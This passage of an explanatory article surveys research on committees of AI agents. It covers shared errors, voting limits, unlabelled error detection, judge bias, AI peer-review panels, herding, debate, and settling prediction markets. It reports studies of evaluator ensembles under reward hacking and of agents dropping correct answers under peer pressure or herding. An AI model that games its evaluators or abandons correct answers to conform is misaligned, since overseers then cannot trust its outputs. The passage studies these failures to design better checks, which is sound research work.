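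At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Each question had four options, so if all 15 had guessed at random, at least one would have been right 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, though Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers but that voting can't recover them.

### Questions that every agent gets wrong

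If every agent gets a question wrong, no vote or judge that picks one of their answers can be right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the share of such questions β. Any method that picks one of the agents' answers therefore has an accuracy of at most 1 − β. For Kohli's panel on MNLI, this limit is 94.9%, far above the vote's 72.0% accuracy.

Chen proves that error correlations between pairs of agents cannot determine β when there are three or more agents. In both patterns above, all the correlations are zero, but β is 0% in pattern A and 9% in pattern B. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted only 2.3%. Chen's explanation is that some problems cause all the models to fail at once, which pairwise correlations don't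 fully capture.

Multiple-choice tests can hide this, because with enough models, at least one is likely to guess correctly. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in both multiple-choice and free-form formats. With options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models failed on the same 10 questions (12.7%). A panel of five language models graded the free-form answers, so shared grading errors may have affected that figure.

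A developer can estimate how much a committee could gain by grading all the agents on the same sample of questions and comparing the ceiling with the best agent's accuracy. On MATH-500, the best model scored 83.6% and the ceiling was 94.8%, so perfect selection would add 11.2 points. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 17 failures, and the 95% interval for β runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

Real selection methods may capture little of the possible gain. Chen tried four ways of choosing the best model for each question, using 15 models on an easier mix of questions. The most successful captured about 9% of the gain, too little to distinguish from zero. Even perfect selection fails when every agent is wrong. The committee then needs a new answer, which may come from further work, new evidence or a reviewer who doesn't share the agents' mistake.

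## Finding shared errors without knowing the right answers

The shared-error figures in the previous section all come from questions with known answers. A deployed committee rarely has an answer key, and when two agents make the same mistake, their agreement hides it. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested how much of this hidden error a developer can find without an answer key. They had 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge whether fixed claims were true. The claims came from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, inferences from one text to another, and film reviews.

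### How two error rates combine

False agreement means that two agents both accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each agent accepts. If the errors are independent, both agents accept a share p₁p₂. More generally, rearranging the previous section's formula for the error correlation, ρ, gives

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The square roots are the standard deviations of the two agents' errors. For error rates of 10% and 5%, they are 0.30 and 0.218. The last column below gives the share of the more accurate agent's errors that the other agent exposes by disagreeing.

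| Error correlation | False agreement | Errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 | 5% | 0% |

The bottom row is the worst case, because two agents cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes. A disagreement check on the same two agents could therefore expose nearly all of the better agent's errors or none of them.

### Counting contradictions

Calculating false agreement this way requires labels (known right answers). Gorbett and colleagues instead ask each agent about a claim and its complement, chosen so that exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two agents each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and a developer can count such cases without knowing which claim is false. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, because the rate of false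 agreement cannot be lower.

In Gorbett and colleagues' worked example, two agents judge 100 pairs. They both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so false agreement is 10%. In six of those 10 pairs, they also both accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other four, at least one agent rejects the true claim.

If both agents accept a false claim and reject its true opposite, they contradict neither themselves nor each other. Suppose they both accept that 61 is greater than 72 and reject that it is less. Someone who couldn't compare the numbers would see two consistent agents in agreement, just as if both were right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no further analysis of the same unlabelled verdicts can raise the floor on false agreement without assumptions about which claims are true. The only guaranteed ceiling on false agreement is the share of pairs on which both agents accept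 a common claim. For the models' own answers, the median ceiling was between 71% and 94%, depending on the dataset, while median false agreement was between 2% and 33%.

The floor also depends on the two statements in each pair contradicting each other. "Some critics liked the film" and "some critics disliked the film" can both be true, so two agents that accept both may be right. A developer who generates complements automatically has to check for such pairs.

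### How much the floor found

The models in the study tended to accept claims, which forces their errors to overlap. If two agents each accept 60% of false claims, their errors must overlap on at least 20% of false claims. To remove this effect, Gorbett and colleagues adjusted each model's threshold until it accepted as many claims as a trained classifier did. When two models then accepted the same claim, it was false in 8% to 37% of cases for the median pair of models on three of the datasets. The floor on this rate, computed without labels, was 2% to 11%. On simple facts, the shared claim was false in less than 3% of cases.

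A low floor is weak evidence that agents share few errors. The floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement before the adjustment and 30% to 78% after it. For one kind of classifier trained on both claims in each pair, it accounted for 5% on the passage questions. In 73% of the false agreements in that case, both classifiers had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Training agents to avoid contradicting themselves could therefore lower the floor without reducing false agreement.

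Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question is a similar check, since an agent that changes its answer must have been wrong at least once. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that part of models' apparent confidence on science questions came from the position of the options. An agent that picks the same wrong answer in every order would pass this check too.

### Reading activations and mixing model families

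A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, may contain information that its answer leaves out. Gorbett and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use activations to separate true claims from false ones. Replacing the models' answers with predictions from the simpler of two kinds of probe lowered false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, averaged over pairs of models and all five datasets.

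The probes shared fewer errors than the answers because they made fewer errors overall. In the formula, the part expected from independent errors, p₁p₂, fell from 9.3% for the answers to 5.4% for the probes, while the part due to correlation barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. The error correlation was 0.25 for the answers and 0.28 for the probes. The probes had the advantage of training on labelled claims.

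Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but had little effect on false agreement. The study measured this with two kinds of probe, one that compares a claim's activations with the average activations for true and false claims, and one that uses logistic regression.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, averages | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, averages | 9.8% | 8.9% |
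| Error correlation, logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic regression | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed pairs. They were also less accurate than average, which made mixing look worse. Without them, false agreement for logistic regression was 8.4% in both columns, and the gain for the other probe was still about one point. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a pair is much more informative than knowing which companies made the models.

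Stronger models' errors are also only slightly more correlated within families than across them. Among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mix of tasks. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

### Choosing which agreements to review

The floor gives a minimum rate of shared error but doesn't locate the mistakes that involve no contradiction. To find them, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' activations. It ranks the claims that both probes accept by how likely each is to be false.

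They scored the ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false agreement ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.82 on datasets it had trained on. Across datasets, 31% to 48% of the claims in the top tenth of its ranking were false, compared with 5% to 18% in a random selection. On new datasets, it scored between 0.64 and 0.66. For one kind of probe, the ranking was worse than chance in 67 of 428 combinations of model pair and dataset.

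A simpler ranking did as well or better on new data. It puts an agreement near the top if either probe was close to its decision boundary, and it needs no examples of false agreement. It scored 0.77 with logistic regression and 0.71 with the other probe. The probes still need labelled training data, and developers who can use a model only through a paid interface usually can't see its activations.

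### A bias common to every judge

Many committees give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose every judge gives a long answer 8 points and a short answer 6. The scores would be the same whether the long answer is two points better or the answers are equally good and every judge adds two points for length.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this is a general limit. A judge's score is the answer's quality q plus an error e. For any amount h, which can differ from answer to answer,

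q + e = (q + h) + (e − h).

If every judge's error rises by the same amount and true quality falls by that amount, all the scores stay the same, and so do the disagreements between judges. No calculation on the scores alone can therefore separate a bias common to all the judges from real quality.

A panel whose judges disagree less can have larger errors. If each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all the judges share and an independent part u, the average of n judges has error variance Var(c) + Var(u)/n, but their disagreement depends only on Var(u). For nine judges with Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 9, the error variance of the average is 1. With Var(c) = 4 and Var(u) = 0.9, the judges disagree far less, but the error variance is 4.1.

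Shared errors do more damage when a committee picks the best of many answers, because it is more likely to pick one that every judge overrates. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, the expected overrating from picking the best of K answers is at most √(2 ln K) standard deviations of the panel's average error. This limit is 1.2 standard deviations for two answers and 2.6 for 32.

Getting past the limit takes outside information or an extra assumption. The consistency floor relies on exactly one claim in each pair being true. CARE, Zhao and colleagues' method from the previous section, normally assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. In Afrin and Shihab's test with five judges and 32 answers to each maths problem, neither CARE nor any of four other methods chose significantly better answers than a plain average. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of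 the time, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) instead assumes that errors are independent once the truth and the observed features of each case are fixed, and recommends collecting labels when this assumption is doubtful.

Adding one stronger model as a reference doesn't remove the problem. If a developer measures each judge's error as its distance from the reference, any mistake in the reference shifts all the measured errors together and looks like a bias the judges share. Two references with unrelated errors would solve this in theory. But on open-ended prompts, the two reference models that Afrin and Shihab tried tended slightly toward opposite rankings of the answers (rank correlation −0.21).

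### Auditing dependence on questions with known answers

Another option is to measure how agents depend on one another on test questions with known answers, then apply the results when the agents judge new material. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias in LLM Judges*, audited 18 models from six families this way, using 1,000 biology and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark.

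The audit has to allow for difficulty, because even independent models tend to fail together on hard questions. For each pair of models, Kuai and colleagues estimate a question's difficulty from the share of the other 16 models that get it wrong. They then estimate how often each model in the pair fails at that difficulty. If each should fail an easy question 10% of the time, they should both fail it 1% of the time if their errors are independent. The first score adds up the shared failures beyond this expected rate, giving more weight to easy questions.

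The other score measures whether the two models choose the same wrong option more often than that option's general appeal would explain. If the other models' mistakes are spread evenly over nine wrong options, two models would match by chance 11% of the time. If 70% of those mistakes fall on one tempting option, they would match about half the time, so a match counts for less. Kuai and colleagues compare each score with simulations of independent models to check whether it could be due to chance.

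They found significant dependence within and between model families, including among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also had three models judge answers to 1,000 law and business questions. When a judge depended more on the model it was grading, its approvals of that model's answers were less reliable than its approvals in general. The rank correlation between dependence and this loss of reliability was 0.51 for joint failures and 0.52 for matching wrong options, compared with 0.06 for ordinary error correlation.

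Differences in model accuracy, as well as dependence, may explain part of the result. Even if a judge has no special bias towards a weaker model, its approvals of that model's answers are less reliable because more of them are wrong. The result also changes with the weight on easy questions. On a set of maths problems, the rank correlation for joint failures was 0.44 with the main setting, 0.03 with no extra weight and 0.28 with a stronger weight.

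This kind of audit can identify pairs of models that fail together more often than question difficulty predicts, but it can't show whether the cause is common training data, copying between models or something else. It also misses mistakes that every model makes. If all 16 other models fail a question, the audit treats the question as maximally hard and gives it no weight in the joint-failure score.

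Knowing the dependence between judges also did little to improve voting. In a test with three judges, a majority vote was right 84.7% of the time. Weighting judges by accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and accounting for dependence as well raised it to 88.2%.

### What a small labelled sample adds

The most direct way to estimate shared error is to check a random sample of the answers the agents agreed on. If 10 of 100 are wrong, the 95% interval for the true error rate runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. If 3 of 25 are wrong, it runs from 2.5% to 31%. Checking a few dozen answers can therefore reveal a serious problem, but it can't show that shared errors are rare.

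Estimating the correlation is harder, because joint errors are uncommon. For the agents with error rates of 10% and 5%, the rate of false agreement was 0.5% with independent errors and 2.5% with a correlation of 0.3. A sample of 100 false claims would contain no false agreements 61% of the time in the first case and 8% in the second. Guarantees about the best of many answers need even more data. Afrin and Shihab's bound was uninformative with 80 labelled pairs of answers, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

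A committee's verdicts on answers that people haven't checked can reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate how many answers are correct. Suppose a committee marks 90% of 2,000 answers as correct. In a random sample of 100, it marks 88 as correct, but people find that only 80 are. The committee overestimated by 8 points in the sample, so the corrected figure for all 2,000 answers is 82%. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) adapts to small evaluations. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels. The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist often peaked when agreement was "almost perfect".

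Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the savings were smaller.

Labels collected for one agent may also give the wrong correction for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies a correction that divides by J, the share of right answers a judge passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. The correction therefore turns an error of one percentage point in the pass rate into an error of 2.6 points for Qwen and about 11 for Gemma. Using the same labels to correct both models' scores on these questions made the better model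 look like the worse one, with high apparent confidence.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also warns against carrying a judge's error rates from one agent to another. It recommends checking a random sample in which every case has a known chance of selection, though the chances can differ between cases. For example, a developer could check a random half of the agreements that a detector ranks as risky and 5% of the rest, then count each error found in the risky group as two and each error found in the rest as 20. If the detector works badly on new data, the estimated number of errors becomes less precise but stays right on average.

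## Eight AI reviewers of conference papers, and what changes when they read one another

Peer review at machine-learning conferences gives committee members several chances to influence one another. Reviewers first score a paper separately. The authors then write a rebuttal, and the reviewers discuss the paper. Finally, an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews, decides whether to accept it. Some conferences publish records of this process, so researchers can replace the reviewers with AI agents and compare the results at each stage.

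In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) used panels of up to eight models from different families to review 1,404 submissions to six conferences from 2021 to 2025. Individual models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as other humans' scores did, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Even their pooled reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

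An example with made-up correlations shows how good reviewers can form a weak panel. Suppose each model and each person has an error variance of 1, and the error correlation is 0.1 between people and 0.4 between models. The average score of eight models then has an error variance of (1 + 7 × 0.4) / 8 = 0.475. For k people it is (1 + (k − 1) × 0.1) / k, which equals 0.475 when k is 2.4. Even with an unlimited number of such models, the average score would be only as accurate as that of three people.

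### Human judgment as the yardstick

This study counts a departure from the human reviewers' judgment as an "error", but nobody knows which papers were really good. Human reviewers also miss much of what other humans notice. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared the points two human committees made about the same papers and found that only about one in three had even a loose match in the other committee's reviews. The AI reviewers' miss rate of 33% to 47% doesn't look bad by comparison, although the two studies matched points differently and eight reviews cover more ground than a typical committee's.

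Some of the missed weaknesses may not have been real. An AI checker in the same study found evidence in the papers against 34% of the human reviewers' claims on which it reached a clear verdict. That figure probably overstates how often the reviewers were wrong, because the checker read the final version of each paper and the authors may have fixed some flaws by then.

AI reviews may be better than human ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' result, since a panel of excellent reviewers can still share blind spots, but it means that some of the panel's departures from human opinion could be improvements.

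The human baseline isn't purely human either. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an estimate that reviewers used AI assistance to write at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) finds that human and AI-assisted reviews of the same paper have become less independent in content as well as wording. Both trends would tend to make AI panels look closer to human reviewers than they are.

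Planting errors in papers avoids the problem, because the researchers then know what a reviewer should find. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did this with astrophysics papers and recorded which errors each of six AI reviewing systems caught. Correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. Two of the best systems had a correlation of 0.27 overall and only about 0.04 on errors in citations and numbers. Systems that work differently may therefore complement each other better than models that receive the same prompt.

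Models can also disagree in their recommendations. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) asked four models to review 200 articles already published in leading journals. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. Detection rates for a planted flaw ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%. These differences don't show that the models are independent, because a harsh reviewer and a lenient one can score every paper differently and still overrate the same papers relative to the rest.

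### What happened when the reviewers read one another

Wei and colleagues found that the AI reviewers moved together through the rebuttal, discussion and decision, and that their shared errors persisted. *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that after the models read the other reviews, their ratings became closer to one another but no closer to the human ratings.

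Human reviewers do something similar. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* describes a 2017 experiment on grant applications in which discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them. If discussion had led each panel towards an application's true merit, the panels should have moved closer to one another. In a separate study of 65 medical grant proposals, two panels agreed with each other equally well whether they discussed the proposals or just averaged their scores.

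Newsroom America describes a separate experiment that Wei and colleagues ran on the final decision. Nine AI decision-makers read the reviews of each paper and recommended accepting or rejecting it. All nine contradicted the conference's real decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. For one rejected paper, all nine recommended acceptance after reading the AI reviews, but a majority recommended rejection after reading the human ones.

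The comparison favours human reviews, because the real area chairs had read those same reviews before deciding. An AI decision-maker given the human reviews should match the area chairs' decisions more often, even if the AI reviews are just as good. The difference between 5.8% and 11.2% therefore doesn't measure how many decisions the AI reviews made worse. But both figures show that unanimity among the nine is a poor guide to what a conference would decide. If each decision-maker independently disagreed with the conference on 30% of papers, all nine would disagree with it on about one paper in 50,000.

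The team tried six remedies, including using more diverse models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. Wei and colleagues conclude that AI reviews are useful for raising concerns, but that a panel should not score papers from start to finish without a human involved.

More elaborate discussion may not produce better feedback either. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) tested this on 44 economics meta-analyses. Each paper's authors ranked three AI reports on it by usefulness, without knowing which system wrote which. They preferred the report from a single pass by a frontier model to those from two debate tools that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win.

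### Herding when agents see only a count

Agents can sway one another without exchanging arguments. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose unfamiliar songs to download. Music Lab ran several isolated copies of the same market, called worlds. If a song becomes a hit in one world and fails in another, its quality can't explain the difference.

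Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent picked four titles, read those lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each of 13 models, the team created 17 worlds:

- In one independent world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing anyone else's choices.
- In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations every song had received so far, with the titles in random order.
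- In eight strong-influence worlds of the same size, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

The team used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far songs' shares of recommendations in an influence world differed from their shares in the independent world. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all the songs, where p is a song's share in the influence world and q is its share in the independent world, and it is zero when all the shares match. Averaged over the models, the divergence under weak influence was about nine times as high as in Music Lab, and under strong influence four times as high.

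The second measure, unpredictability, compares the influence worlds with one another. If a song gets 10% of recommendations in one world and 2% in another, the difference is eight percentage points. The team averaged this difference over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. Two random halves of the independent world differed very little, so the variation between influence worlds came almost entirely from the agents' reactions to earlier choices. For every model under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent world did.

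People made early mistakes too, but they tended to recover. In Music Lab, under weak influence, the correlation between a song's popularity and its independent appeal rose from 0.63 in the first half of the experiment to 0.77 in the second. Under strong influence, it rose from 0.58 to 0.66, while the average change for the language models was close to zero.

More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, a model's divergence had a rank correlation of −0.85 with its score on an index of general capability. GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much. Today's best models may therefore herd less than the averages suggest, although the less susceptible models didn't reliably correct themselves either.

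The comparison with people is rough, because the Music Lab participants listened to different songs and could sample as many as they liked. People also favoured songs near the top of the list for reasons unrelated to popularity, which probably exaggerates human herding under strong influence. A more important limitation for committees is that choosing a song has no right answer, so the experiment shows that visible counts pull agents away from their independent judgments, but not that they make those judgments worse. Each world also contained copies of only one model.

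### Why debate alone need not raise accuracy

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue mathematically in *Debate or Vote* that exchanging answers does not change an agent's expected accuracy. In their model, an agent keeps a weight for each possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent, including itself, that chose that answer.

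Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If all five answer correctly, the weights become 8 and 2, and each agent is then right 80% of the time. If only one answers correctly, the weights become 4 and 6, and each agent is right 40% of the time. On average, three of the five answer correctly, which gives weights of 6 and 4, or 60% again. The agents' expected accuracy after the next round always equals their current accuracy, and a quantity with this property is called a martingale.

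Debate can still make the committee's majority vote less accurate, because it makes the agents more likely to be wrong at the same time. Before debate, the majority of these five agents is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, the majority is right only 66.7% of the time, even though each agent is still right 60% of the time on average.

Choi and colleagues' proof requires the average belief of the agents whose answers an agent reads to equal that agent's own belief. This holds when all the agents start alike and everyone reads everyone, though the team extends the argument to mixed groups by tracking the group's collective belief. The proof also makes a stronger assumption, that agents only count answers, so they can't notice a flaw in someone's algebra or learn a fact that only another agent had. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the HiddenBench tasks, where agents talked in order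 to share private facts. It also leaves out any benefit from a second chance to think, which Fortuna and Bertalanič's agents probably had.

The team also tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy when every agent read every other agent's response.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
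| Majority vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Majority vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate did worse than the theorem alone would suggest. On arithmetic, Qwen's majority vote fell from 99% without debate to 76% after two rounds. But two rounds of debate raised accuracy on medical questions from 82.4% to 84.2% when the team gave the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. The models were small ones from 2024, and a larger Qwen model lost almost no accuracy from debate on two benchmarks.

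Choi and colleagues then changed the rules so that agents could revise only wrong answers. After five rounds of debate, Qwen's average rose from about 71% to 83%. No real committee can follow this rule, because it would need to know which answers are correct. A practical substitute lets agents keep an answer that matches the previous round's majority. It raised the average to 75%, still below the 76.9% from voting without debate.

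### Harmful and helpful revisions

Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, points out that trying to get the same benefit by blocking only harmful revisions is no easier than the original problem. A revision is harmful if the agent abandons a right answer, so to recognise one, a committee must recognise that the first answer was right.

Hu tested this by having models answer multiple-choice questions, then telling them that several other agents disagreed. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. When told that three other agents had all chosen the reverse, it switched. A filter would have to identify the correct answer to block this switch.

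Signals such as a model's stated confidence or the probabilities it assigned to the answers gave some indication of whether its first answer was right. The best available signal distinguished right first answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.89 (0.5 is chance), depending on the model and the questions. But a confidence threshold that caught about 95% of harmful revisions also blocked most of the helpful ones, so it wasn't a useful filter. The models' written reasons for changing their answers were no better than chance for distinguishing harmful revisions from helpful ones.

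Hu also altered the models' activations to make them trust their first answers more or less. Within the range that a developer might use, this changed how often the models revised their answers, but it affected harmful and helpful revisions almost equally.

The measure can overstate how much revision helps. It counts every change from a wrong first answer as helpful, but on a question with more than two options the new answer may also be wrong.

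Hu's result may explain why discouraging conformity didn't solve the problem for Wei and colleagues' reviewers. Suppose an agent first answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After reading the others' answers, it abandons 70 right answers and corrects 90 wrong ones, which leaves it with 720 right. If an instruction to resist conformity halves both kinds of revision, the agent abandons 35 right answers and corrects 45 wrong ones, so it ends with 710 right and is less accurate despite being more independent. The same instruction would help if the others were mostly wrong. If the agent abandoned 140 right answers and corrected 30 wrong ones, it would end with 590 right, and halving both kinds of revision would raise this to 645.

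The limit applies to signals that come from the agent itself. A test of the code, a retrieved document or a calculation can show that the first answer was wrong, whatever the agent believed. In Hu's experiments the agents saw only how many others disagreed and, in some versions, how confident they were, so they had no arguments or facts to check. The agents abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when the others were unanimously wrong as when the others were divided. A committee should therefore avoid presenting a divided vote to its agents as a consensus, especially since groups that started mostly wrong usually ended in a wrong consensus.

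### Storing first judgments

Each agent should therefore record its answer, confidence and supporting evidence before it sees anything from the others. The committee can then treat initial agreement differently from agreement that appeared later.

Suppose five agents are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, err independently and start from even odds. Each vote has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. The agents first vote 3 to 2 for yes, and after a discussion all five say yes. Counting the final answers as five independent votes gives odds of 2.33⁵, about 69 to 1, or 98.6%, well above the first section's 93% threshold for acting. But if the two agents switched only because they were outnumbered, the discussion added no evidence. Two of the three original yes votes cancel the two no votes, which leaves odds of 2.33 to 1, or 70%, and the committee should escalate.

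If the two agents switched because someone produced a new document, the committee should count that document as one evidence item, even though it changed two votes. With a likelihood ratio of 9, it would raise the odds to 21 to 1, a probability of 95.5%. For each revision, the committee should therefore keep a short record of what the agent had read and which new fact, test or correction led it to switch. In Hu's test, agents' stated reasons were a poor guide to which revisions were harmful, so the committee should also check that the fact is new and supports the answer.

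When agents hold different facts, as on HiddenBench, a committee should keep the facts that come out in discussion after the first vote. It can then ask agents that didn't take part in the discussion to judge the combined evidence separately.

Stored answers also let a developer measure whether discussion helps. On past cases with known outcomes, the developer can count how often an agent changed a right answer to a wrong one and how often it did the reverse. If changes from right to wrong are more common, the committee should vote without discussion on cases of that kind.

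Agents can make the same errors even when they cast their first votes separately, so even a unanimous first vote from agents like Wei and colleagues' reviewers would be much weaker evidence than 69 to 1.

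## Settling prediction markets: acting only when all agents agree

A committee has to decide how much agreement is enough to act on, even when its agents record their first answers separately. Prediction markets are a useful test because the right answers eventually become known and mistakes cost money. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. After the deadline, someone has to settle the market by deciding whether the event happened.

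People settle most prediction markets. Kalshi's staff check sources named in advance, such as official statistics, and a committee reviews unclear cases. Polymarket uses a system from UMA in which anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a deposit. The outcome stands unless someone challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. Only about 1.5% of proposals are challenged, but challenges lead to a vote of two to four days among holders of UMA's token. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) puts the trading volume of Polymarket's disputed markets at $972 million. It found that language models were poor at predicting which markets would be disputed but reliable at resolving the disputes.

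In the Yale thesis *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested whether a committee of AI agents could settle the clear cases and leave the rest to people.

### Three models with the same evidence

For each question, Kota's program ran one web search and gave the same sources, ten at most, to GPT-5 Nano (which several of the thesis's tables call GPT-4o), DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The search excluded pages published more than a day after the market's resolution date. Each agent answered yes or no and stated its confidence from 0 to 1. The 1,189 questions came from Kalshi markets that closed after April 2025, and Kota counted Kalshi's decision as the right answer. Always answering no would have been right 59.0% of the time.

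| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek V3) | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after debate | 76.11% |

The weighted vote got 12 more questions right than DeepSeek alone. Kota calls this gain statistically significant, but the reported tests compare the committee methods with one another, not with DeepSeek.

Three independent agents, each 82% accurate, would reach about 91% accuracy by majority vote. These agents fell far short of that because their errors were correlated, with pairwise correlations from 0.529 to 0.689. By Kish's formula, the three agents were equivalent to 1.36 independent votes. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77.0% of the time.

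### Did debate spread mistakes?

The debate had one round of revision. Kota argues that confidently wrong agents persuaded others to abandon correct answers. An agent can check each step of an argument in arithmetic, but when the evidence is ambiguous, a well-argued wrong interpretation can be hard to tell from the right one. GPT-5 Nano, whose errors were the least correlated with the others', abandoned 26 right answers and corrected 16 wrong ones, while DeepSeek abandoned 3 and corrected 9. Either difference could be due to chance.

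Persuasion accounts for almost none of the seven-point drop in accuracy. The agents changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two. Their final scores imply that they were right only 75% to 76% of the time before they read anything from one another, while the same models scored 81% to 82% in the run without debate. Something about the debate run made the first answers worse, perhaps its different prompt, which told agents to rely only on the evidence provided. Comparing votes before and after discussion within the same run would have tested debate more fairly.

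In the debate results, when all three agents agreed from the start, they were right on 80.2% of 1,002 questions. When they agreed only after reading one another's reasoning, they were right on 56.9% of 58 questions, little better than the 52.7% on questions where they never agreed. A rule that requires unanimity should therefore use the agents' first answers.

### How the agents went wrong

Kota sorts the errors into five types and gives examples, but doesn't count how common each type is. Persuasion during debate is one type, and the other four can occur without any discussion:

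- Retrieval failure means that the search missed the decisive source. One question was whether Glen Powell would host an episode of the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. The agents received ten articles about the season's hosts, none of which mentioned Powell.
- A temporal reasoning error is a mistake about what the dates of the sources imply. One question was whether the S&P 500 index would exceed 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. The sources contained only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the agents took the lack of later figures to mean that the index had not reached that level.
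- Hallucination means that an agent invented a fact or misstated the question. Asked whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album, one agent looked for a performer with that name. The other two said that the word wasn't in their sources, which covered the lyrics extensively.
- Shared bias means that every agent misinterpreted the evidence in the same way. One question was whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three agents answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

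In all four examples, the right answer was yes and the agents unanimously said no. They took a lack of confirmation as proof that the event hadn't happened. The instructions also gave them no way to say that the evidence was insufficient. Kota recommends adding this option, which UMA's own AI system already has as a "Too Early" answer. If one agent chose it while the others answered no, the committee would escalate.

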